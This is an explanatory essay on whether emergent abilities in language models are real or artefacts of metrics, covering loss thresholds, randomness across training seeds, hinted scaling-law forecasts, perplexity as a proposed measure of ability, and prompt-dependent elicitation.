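A small test set makes the contrast stronger, because the lowest nonzero accuracy it can measure is one divided by the number of questions. A model with p = 0.3 has a true five-token accuracy of 0.24%. It would score zero on a 100-question test 78% of the time, but would get about five questions right on a 2,000-question test. A logical arguments task that Wei's group listed as emergent has only 32 questions.

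The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and one step of their derivation uses what they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". This matters because it changes the size of the effect. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the problems and every token wrong on the other half. Then p averages 0.5, but exact-match accuracy is 50%, not the 3% that independence predicts. Real errors lie between these extremes, since a model that fails to carry a 1 can get several digits wrong at once. The more errors cluster in this way, the less exact match obscures gradual gains in per-token accuracy.

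### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples for each task. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

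That is good evidence that the metric shapes these curves, but weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the data would not show a bend between those two sizes.

The second test used published BIG-Bench results. To find possible cases of emergence, the researchers applied a score from the BIG-Bench project. For results y₁, y₂, … from models in order of size, the score is

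$$\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% give a score of 4, and results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 43% give 43. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench produced high scores. A hand-made list of emergent abilities by Jason Wei told a similar story: two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases. One was exact string match. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

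The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. The more direct evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. They also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

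In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly as they grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers classifying handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they received credit only for getting several images in a row right. These results prove that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but they can't show that it caused the jumps in language models.

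### Jumps on multiple-choice tasks

Five of the eight main examples in Wei's paper are classification tasks, including MMLU and Word in Context. In these tasks the model picks one of a few options, so p^L does not apply because there is no string of tokens to get right. Wei and colleagues therefore called all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation at best, a year before Schaeffer's group made the full argument.

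The reply is that multiple-choice grading has a discontinuity of its own. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing, and raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns full marks. That is true of a single question, but a benchmark averages over many. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the measured ability at scale s as

$$A_s = P\{Z_s > \tau\},$$

where Z is an underlying continuous score and τ the threshold for success. How sharply A rises depends on how much Z varies from question to question. Let Z follow a bell curve whose average rises in five equal steps, from 2 below the threshold to 2 above it. If its standard deviation is 1, the share of correct answers goes 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 98%. If it is 0.25, the share goes 0%, 0%, 50%, 100%, 100%. So the grading rule produces a jump only when the questions are about equally hard for the models. That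 is implausible for MMLU, whose questions range from high-school to professional exams.

Wei's group also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA showed emergence. Among the small models, loss fell steadily with scale even while accuracy stayed at its floor. This supports Schaeffer's case, since something was clearly improving. But on the three classification tasks, the probabilities that the small models gave to wrong answers rose too. The gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers widened only at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply.

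A model's loss on the correct answer can fall without the model getting any closer to choosing that answer. For example, a small model might give each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.10 and spread the remaining 0.60 over other tokens, while a larger model gives each letter 0.25. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct letter (1.39 instead of 2.30) because it has learned to answer with a letter, but it still gives the correct letter no more probability than the other three.

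On the three tasks that require written answers, the loss fell throughout but began to fall faster at the point of emergence. Wei's group also rescored three emergent tasks with written answers, not including word unscrambling, using metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words. The jump remained under every metric. This result is weaker than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both BLEU and ROUGE drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 0.05 to 0.10. BLEU also gives zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends on matching runs of four words.

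### Choosing the metric afterwards

A critic can accept every step of the argument and still reject the word "mirage". Any curve with a jump can be smoothed by some transformation, and the image experiments show that it is just as easy to make a smooth curve jump. Smoothness under one metric is therefore weak evidence that the jump is a mirage, unless there is a reason to prefer that metric.

Exact match is the natural choice for someone who needs a correct sum. Edit distance treats 6,824 and 1,823 as equally good attempts at 6,823. Wei and colleagues similarly consider exact match the only sensible score for unscrambling words, because the task tests whether a model can manipulate the words in its input, and partial credit for matching words would not measure that. In the final version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, which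 might have thresholds.

The case for continuous metrics is stronger for forecasting, because a probability may show how far a model is from succeeding, which an accuracy of zero does not. Both sides can be right, since one is asking what a model can be used for and the other how it is changing. As a sensible compromise, *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests trusting a claim of emergence more if it holds across different metrics, question subsets and prompts, and if something inside the model changes along with the score. One of its checks is to remove the worked examples from the prompt, because a rival explanation is that emergence is mostly in-context learning.

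### Thresholds in pretraining loss

The argument's weakest premise is that smoothly falling loss implies smoothly rising accuracy on a task. Scaling laws describe the average loss over all text, which can fall smoothly even if the loss on some tokens drops suddenly. If sums made up one token in 100,000, a model could suddenly cut its loss on them by 2 nats and the average would fall by only 0.00002 nats.

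GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion. If accuracy is p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, then its logarithm is proportional to the loss per token, whatever L is. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, this increase in parameters multiplies the average loss by 0.82. If the loss on the sums had fallen at the same rate, accuracy would have reached only about 13%. Reaching 80.2% requires the loss on those answers to fall by a factor of about eleven.

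A sum has only one correct answer, so a model's loss on it can fall to zero, and may well fall faster than the average loss on ordinary text. But the argument then depends on a claim about the loss on sums that does not follow from the general scaling laws. The exponent L magnifies the rise in accuracy but cannot produce most of it.

Du and colleagues tested the premise by training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saving a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. The scores of another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, mostly fell on the same curves.

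Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start as loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Format does not seem to explain the difference, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice layout, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four are simply harder, but nobody has explained why exams and word problems should share a threshold.

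They define an emergent ability accordingly, as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. With performance scaled so that guessing gives 0, it is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where L is now the pretraining loss, η the threshold and f rises as loss falls. For a fixed number of training tokens, loss depends on size as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, with α now positive. The threshold in loss then becomes a threshold in size,

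$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Better or longer training lowers the loss of a model of a given size, so it lets smaller models across. This accounts neatly for the way parameter thresholds have dropped since 2022. (Wei and colleagues had plotted MMLU against perplexity too, but their compute and perplexity were so closely correlated that the plots looked alike.)

The threshold persisted under continuous metrics. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option stayed flat until loss fell below about 2.2, then rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement does not show ability. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that gives each of the four options 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows ability.

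They apply the same reasoning to LaMDA's jumps in performance, which disappear under the Brier score. If Schaeffer's group divided each Brier score by the number of options, random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those baselines on the tasks shown, so the ability would again appear to emerge with scale. The division is their guess, made because some of the published values would otherwise be too low. Their general point about baselines does not depend on it.

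The result from Du and colleagues is the strongest reply to the metric argument, although it has limits. They report continuous metrics for the two exam benchmarks but not for GSM8K, where answers are long and exact-match scoring may still create the flat stretch. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text. Scores also climb gradually once the loss is low enough, so they found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump.

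*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the probability of the correct token itself rises sharply, both during training and across model sizes. If that holds for many tasks, smooth average loss does not imply smooth task performance. The paper describes how average loss could still look smooth, because a model may learn many separate skills abruptly at different times, and the small drops in loss add up to a smooth-looking curve.

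### Easy and hard questions

A flat score can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 56 language models to MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by

$$-(\hat p - 1)^2,$$

where p̂ is the probability of the correct option as a share of the probability on all the available options. A perfect answer scores 0, and guessing among four options scores −0.56. A question counted as hard if the models below the emergence threshold scored badly on it.

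As training compute increased, performance on the easy questions rose, fell, then rose again, while performance on the hard questions fell and then rose. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled, so average performance stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started improving for the second time. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six tasks.

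In one of the hard questions, the model has to complete "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Smaller models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, which is below chance. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would fit without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the question as if the negation weren't there, which makes them worse, and only later take it into account. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

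On hard questions, the probability of a correct answer falls before it rises with scale, which contradicts the premise that it rises smoothly. Using a continuous metric removed the jump in performance for questions in Persian, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still increased sharply.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern. "Easy" means only that small models did well, and one of the easiest questions asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would know. Small models tended to choose "90%", the first option. If they have a preference unrelated to the question, such as for the first letter or the largest number, then questions where it happens to be right will count as easy and the others as hard. The correct answers on MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so a preference for one letter would raise accuracy on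 some questions and lower it on others, leaving the average at 25%. That would explain the cancellation without double descent.

### What is left of sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer's group has since weakened its claim. In the 2023 preprint, it called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, it called the choice "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added in the limitations section that nothing in the paper rules emergence out. The later position fits the evidence much better. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

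Some of the sharpness remains after accounting for the metric. When answers of several tokens are scored by exact match, the metric exaggerates the jump, and a small test set can hide earlier improvement. On exam questions, performance does seem to stay flat and then climb as models grow. Most of the data don't support calling this change of slope a leap, because the published thresholds come from families with very few large models. The evidence on correct-token probability is the best reason to think that some abilities do arrive abruptly, though chance differences between training runs also complicate the interpretation.

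The metric argument does less to remove the unpredictability of emergent abilities than its reputation suggests. The formula p^L predicts accuracy only for someone who already knows how p will change on that task. The loss on correct answers can show progress while accuracy is still at zero, so the 2022 paper does not rule out forecasting in general, though *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that many readers took it as evidence against it. But Du and colleagues could identify the threshold of 2.2 only because some of their models had already crossed it. Wu and Lo did forecast MMLU's rise from models below the threshold, by extending separate curves for easy and hard questions, but they had located the threshold by looking at the full results.

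The Word in Context test shows how one such prediction turned out. When GPT-3 failed it, Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design and still scored at chance with 62 billion parameters, but passed with 540 billion.

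## Chance in training and the prediction of new abilities

PaLM passed the Word in Context test at 540 billion parameters, but that result comes from a single model of that size. Another model trained in the same way with different random choices might have failed. Calling an ability unpredictable can therefore mean that nobody knows whether a given training run will produce it, or that nobody knows how well such runs do on average. As with coin tosses, the average could be known even when the result of a single run is not.

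### Identical runs with different results

Chance enters training through the network's random starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the random seed fixes both, so experimenters can repeat a run changing only the seed. Published scaling curves usually have one run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add long numbers. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model had to learn a method that works on longer sums than it had seen.

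At many sizes the results split into two groups. Some models added 40-digit numbers well, others got almost none right, and few were in between. At larger sizes, more of the models succeeded. These invented scores (in %) for ten runs at three sizes show the idea:

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 78 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
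| Medium | 2 | 81 | 1 | 0 | 84 | 3 | 1 | 79 | 2 | 80 | 33 | 2.5 |
| Large | 88 | 90 | 2 | 87 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 1 | 90 | 88 | 71 | 88 |

The mean rises fairly evenly, because the number of successful runs goes from one to four to eight. The median hardly changes at first and then jumps. A laboratory that trained only run 1 at each size would report that the ability emerges in the large model. With run 2 it would emerge in the medium model, with run 3 it would never appear, and with run 8 it would seem to be lost as models get larger.

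The starting weights a seed produces at one size are unrelated to those it produces at another, so the columns have no meaning of their own. Any combination of one score per row is equally likely. The jump comes at the large size in 43% of these combinations and at the medium size in 29%, while 11% show no sign of the ability.

Let π(N) be the probability that a run of size N succeeds, and S(N) and F(N) the average accuracy of successful and failed runs. Expected accuracy is then

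$$\bar{A}(N) = \pi(N)\,S(N) + \big(1-\pi(N)\big)\,F(N).$$

All three quantities can change smoothly even when individual runs change abruptly. Even someone who knew π(N) exactly could not tell how one run would turn out, unless π(N) was close to 0 or 1.

In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs, mostly rose gradually. Highly successful runs did appear abruptly, when the network reached three layers or, in the experiments on width, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task needs. This minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a curve drawn from one run per size will tend to put the threshold too high.

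The runs still split into two groups when the researchers took the loss on the worst-predicted token of each sum and averaged it over the sums, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split. When a single series of models shows a jump, one model may therefore really have an ability that the next smaller one lacks, but the size at which the jump happens is partly luck.

On another task, counting upwards from one number to another, wider networks succeeded less often at first and then more often, which gave the mean a U shape even though the successful runs kept improving throughout. A similar dip in the success rate could explain some of the U-shaped curves in the literature. It is less likely to explain the pattern Wu and Lo found on MMLU, because they saw it across 56 language models, where luck in single runs should mostly average out.

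Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

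The evidence from real language models is weaker. Training one from scratch 80 times costs too much, so the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the half-billion-parameter model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, depending on the seed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored about 25% or more.

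But a model can also score 25% by guessing, and the models near 0% had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so chance mostly decided whether a model relearned the format. The runs also shared nearly all their starting weights, unlike separate pretraining runs. OpenAI trained each of the eight GPT-3 models only once, so it is unknown how much luck contributed to the jumps in their performance.

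### Attention patterns acquired by chance

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* suggests what the unlucky runs lack. The study used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In the basic test, a model is given a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs could do this by the end of training. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned it. The runs that learned it did so at widely varying points in training, earlier on average in larger models.

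The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, apart. To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the earlier checkpoint but replaced the attention weights of some of its heads with those from the later one. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. These heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, which together make up the induction mechanism. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do the rest of the computation.

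The researchers found similar jumps in other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list. In a task where the model had to pick the right name from a sentence about John and Mary, one head put much of its weight on "John" before the jump and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

Artificial tasks show how hard such patterns can be to find. In one, a single-layer network received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each depending on whether a fixed set of three input bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned these rules in sudden jumps, in an order that varied with the random seed. With 32 input bits, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless the pattern was very simple. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant bits in the 16-bit task, the network learned it smoothly and almost immediately.

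Adding attention heads consistently helped, perhaps because each head searches for the pattern separately. Suppose each head has a 2% chance of finding it during training, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of h heads finds it is

$$1 - 0.98^{h},$$

which is 15% for 8 heads, 48% for 32 and 92% for 128. That would explain how success can become more likely with size without any particular size being necessary. It is an idealised calculation, since the abilities in the study depended on several heads learning complementary patterns.

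The abilities appear suddenly partly because they were tested one prompt at a time. Models learned to handle different prompts for the same task at different points in training, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. A model that succeeds on one prompt may also still fail on others. All ten of the 410-million-parameter runs solved the main copying example, but only seven solved every copying example in a follow-up test. With only ten runs, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, even if none of them succeeds. The models were all small and the tasks elementary, so it is unclear whether the explanation extends to tasks such as competition mathematics.

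### Forecasting from scores near zero

Averaging over seeds does not help if the average is zero, because a curve fitted to scores of 0%, 0% and 1% could go almost anywhere. To get around this, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the benchmark easier by controlled amounts. The method works like this:

1. Choose a benchmark with a correct worked solution for every problem, and give the model part of the solution. The hint level H sets how much. In "truncation", the prompt contains the first part of the solution, up to a share H, reworded so that it doesn't state the answer. In "masking", it contains the whole solution with a random share 1 − H of the words hidden.
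2. Test the small models at many hint levels, so that even weak ones sometimes score above zero.
3. Fit a single formula to all the scores, with both training compute and hint level as inputs.
4. Enter the large model's compute, set H to zero and read off the forecast.

In its simplest form, the formula makes the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with both inputs:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = aC + bH + c,$$

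where A is accuracy, C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and a, b and c are the fitted coefficients. (The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.) For example, measure C from 10²⁰ FLOPs, so that C = 0 there, and let the three coefficients be 2, 8 and −7:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.002% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 26.9% |
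| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 26.9% | | |

The scores without hints are too low to measure, but in the last column each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer (−3, −1, 1). Comparing the two hinted columns shows that half a solution adds 4, so a whole one adds 8. The 10²⁰ model with the whole solution has log-odds of 1. Removing the hint subtracts 8, and increasing compute to 10²³ adds 3 × 2, which gives log-odds of −1, or a 26.9% chance of a correct answer.

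This works only if extra compute helps a model with a hint as much as it helps one without. In van Adrichem and colleagues' data, stronger hints substituted for compute at a roughly constant rate, though the rate was closer to constant in some model families than in others.

The main test used Delphi, a series of open base models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A formula fitted only to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs to the fit reduced the curve's error only to 12 points.

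That forecast used a stronger hint than a partial solution. At each step, the program multiplied a teacher model's next-token scores by H and added them to those of the model under test. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its prompt. Partial solutions gave the weakest models too little help. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when the prompt contained the entire solution. Over long extrapolations, forecasts from masking alone were much too low, and those from truncation alone were much too high. Their average did well because these errors offset each other, which may not happen in another series of models.

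The researchers also tried the averaged method on instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, using competition mathematics and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Across these families and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Much of that improvement comes from cases where the standard curve has nothing to fit and predicts badly. It predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from the two smallest models in that family, but the model scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

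Chance in training affects these forecasts too. Most Delphi sizes originally had a single run, and with only the original runs, the teacher-based forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points over nine choices of which models to fit. With three runs at every size except the largest, the average error was 3.3 points. So a laboratory that wants a good average forecast has to repeat its small runs. The largest Delphi model still has only one run, and chance in that run may account for some of the remaining error.

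Hints can also help to compare weak models. One hinted answer per problem ranked models with nearly equal scores close to zero about as well as five ordinary answers did. But the correct ranking is unclear at that level. On Humanity's Last Exam, seven weak models were in almost unrelated orders when ranked by average accuracy and when ranked by how many problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts.

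The method's biggest limitation is that it needs a known benchmark with verified solutions that spell out the reasoning. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve, because models will already do well on most problems that people can solve and write up. The teacher version also needs a strong model that uses the same tokenizer, and it forecast poorly when the teacher came from the family under test. All the forecasts were for models that already existed, and only Delphi was built as a proper scaling series.

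### The best score a compute budget can buy

A developer choosing a budget may care less about the average run than about what good training can achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below. Most of these models had further training after pretraining. At 10²⁴ FLOPs the curves give:

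| Benchmark | Attainable accuracy |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (difficult BIG-Bench tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH level 5 (hardest competition problems) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

The researchers tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models scored above the curve on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

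An error of two points is large because only 2% of models should be above the curve, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 4%. On average, the curves were off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues checked each new period only within the range of compute that the earlier one covered, so the test shows that the curves were stable over time but doesn't show whether they extrapolate to larger budgets. They accept that a new kind of training could raise the attainable score at any budget.

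They also found that base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. How much a pretrained model indicates about the finished model therefore depends on the task.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of ability

Pretraining loss requires no benchmark and falls predictably with scale, so it is a tempting measure of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the various techniques applied to a model mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. A news report by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that he matched with levels of loss on OpenAI's internal test data:

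| Loss | Model or stage | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | Later model | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | Expected | New abilities that nobody can yet test for |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 40% to 47%. So small changes in loss can accompany very large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss possible on the text, and that small reductions may matter more as models approach it.

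The table matches abilities to losses after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted where on this scale each ability would fall. The same post, which broadly welcomes the proposal, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and to reasoning models. The measure does not capture reasoning in particular, because writing out a chain of thought does not lower a model's loss, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes.

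In his December reply for Anthropic, Jared Kaplan likewise applies loss only to the raw pretrained model, a limit illustrated by the near-equal losses of GPT-4o and o3. This is consistent with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss score about equally, because their study compared base models trained on similar data.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of models' improvement is not reflected in their loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%. The choice of text for measuring perplexity made little difference. If this ratio also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at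 most halve the speed of progress.

Loss also cannot show which runs happened to learn an ability. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, while their MMLU results split into separate groups. Two models can therefore have nearly the same loss even when only one has learned the ability.

Even the timing of the next loss level is hard to forecast. On OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. The faster decline may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's change of tokenizer. An artefact is unlikely, according to the blog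 Don't Worry About the Vase.

Loss is probably most useful for tracking progress across one developer's base models when the test data and tokenizer stay the same. It is a poor substitute for testing the finished product.

### Abilities without a test

A developer with a well-built series of small models, several seeds per size and a benchmark with worked solutions can now forecast a large model's score even when the small models score near zero. The Delphi result suggests that such a forecast can be accurate to within a few points with a thousandth of the compute. But the forecast is of average performance, and if runs of the planned size split into successes and failures, it will not show whether the next run will succeed.

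All of these methods also need a score to fit. Nobody could have used hints to forecast when a model would start solving open mathematical problems, because there were no solutions to take the hints from. A developer could have forecast scores on solved problems instead, but would have had to guess how those scores relate to solving open ones. Developers can extrapolate loss without a benchmark, but a forecast loss of 0.69 indicates an ability only if someone has already seen what models can do at about that loss. Once people notice a new ability and write a test for it, they can run the test on older models and fit a curve, but by then at least one model already has the ability.

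## What a test with or without examples shows about an ability

Running a new test on an older model seems an obvious way to find out when an ability first appeared. But the older model needs a prompt, and its score can depend heavily on which one it gets. "The model can do X" may mean three different things. A model has zero-shot ability if it does X when merely asked, and few-shot ability if it does X after some worked examples. It has elicitable ability if there is at least one prompt under which it does X. With A(p) for the model's accuracy under prompt p, τ for the accuracy that counts as success and 𝒫 for the set of allowed prompts, elicitable ability means

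$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} A(p) \ge \tau.$$

The set includes plain requests and prompts with examples, so a model with zero-shot or few-shot ability also has elicitable ability. Zero-shot ability does not guarantee few-shot ability, since examples can lower a score. The largest GPT-3 model shows how far apart the scores can be:

| Task | Merely asked | With examples | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
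| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 71.2% | at least 71.2% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.2% | at least 80.2% |
| Word in Context (chance 50%) | 0% | about 50% | over 70% |

The figure of over 70% comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who began testing GPT-3 in 2020. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the ability as emerging in PaLM 540B. If Gwern is right, it could already be elicited from GPT-3, which has a third of the parameters and used about an eighth of the training compute, and PaLM was only the first model to pass the benchmark with the usual kind of prompt.

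Trying many prompts and keeping the best inflates a score. On the benchmark's 638 development questions, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about two points, so the best of 100 useless prompts would score about 55%. Luck in choosing the prompt therefore cannot explain a score of 70% on a test of this size.

### One success and many failures

If a model scores clearly above chance with even one prompt, it has an ability that prompting can elicit. A low score shows only that one prompt failed, and another might work. As Gwern wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". According to the blog post *GPT-3*, which compares prompts for writing fiction, a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The post compares five story openings generated from each of four introductions and reports that the best prose followed "Here is an award winning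 short story". The same person predicted the ranking and judged the stories informally, so the comparison is an illustration rather than a measurement.

Examples don't guarantee a good prompt. Gwern cites Reynolds and McDonell (2021), who found that GPT-3 translated French worse with Brown and colleagues' ten-example prompt than with only the labels "French:" and "English:". Apparently the examples looked like a narrative to continue. Even adding commas to numbers greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic, because the commas changed how the tokenizer split the digits.

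Even short prompts are far too numerous to try them all, so no realistic number of failures can rule out a prompt that works. Failures are still evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a working prompt exists and that none does, and then runs a search that would find one 80% of the time if it existed. If the search fails, the probability that a working prompt exists falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

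The weak point is the 80%, because nobody knows how often a search misses prompts that nobody has found.

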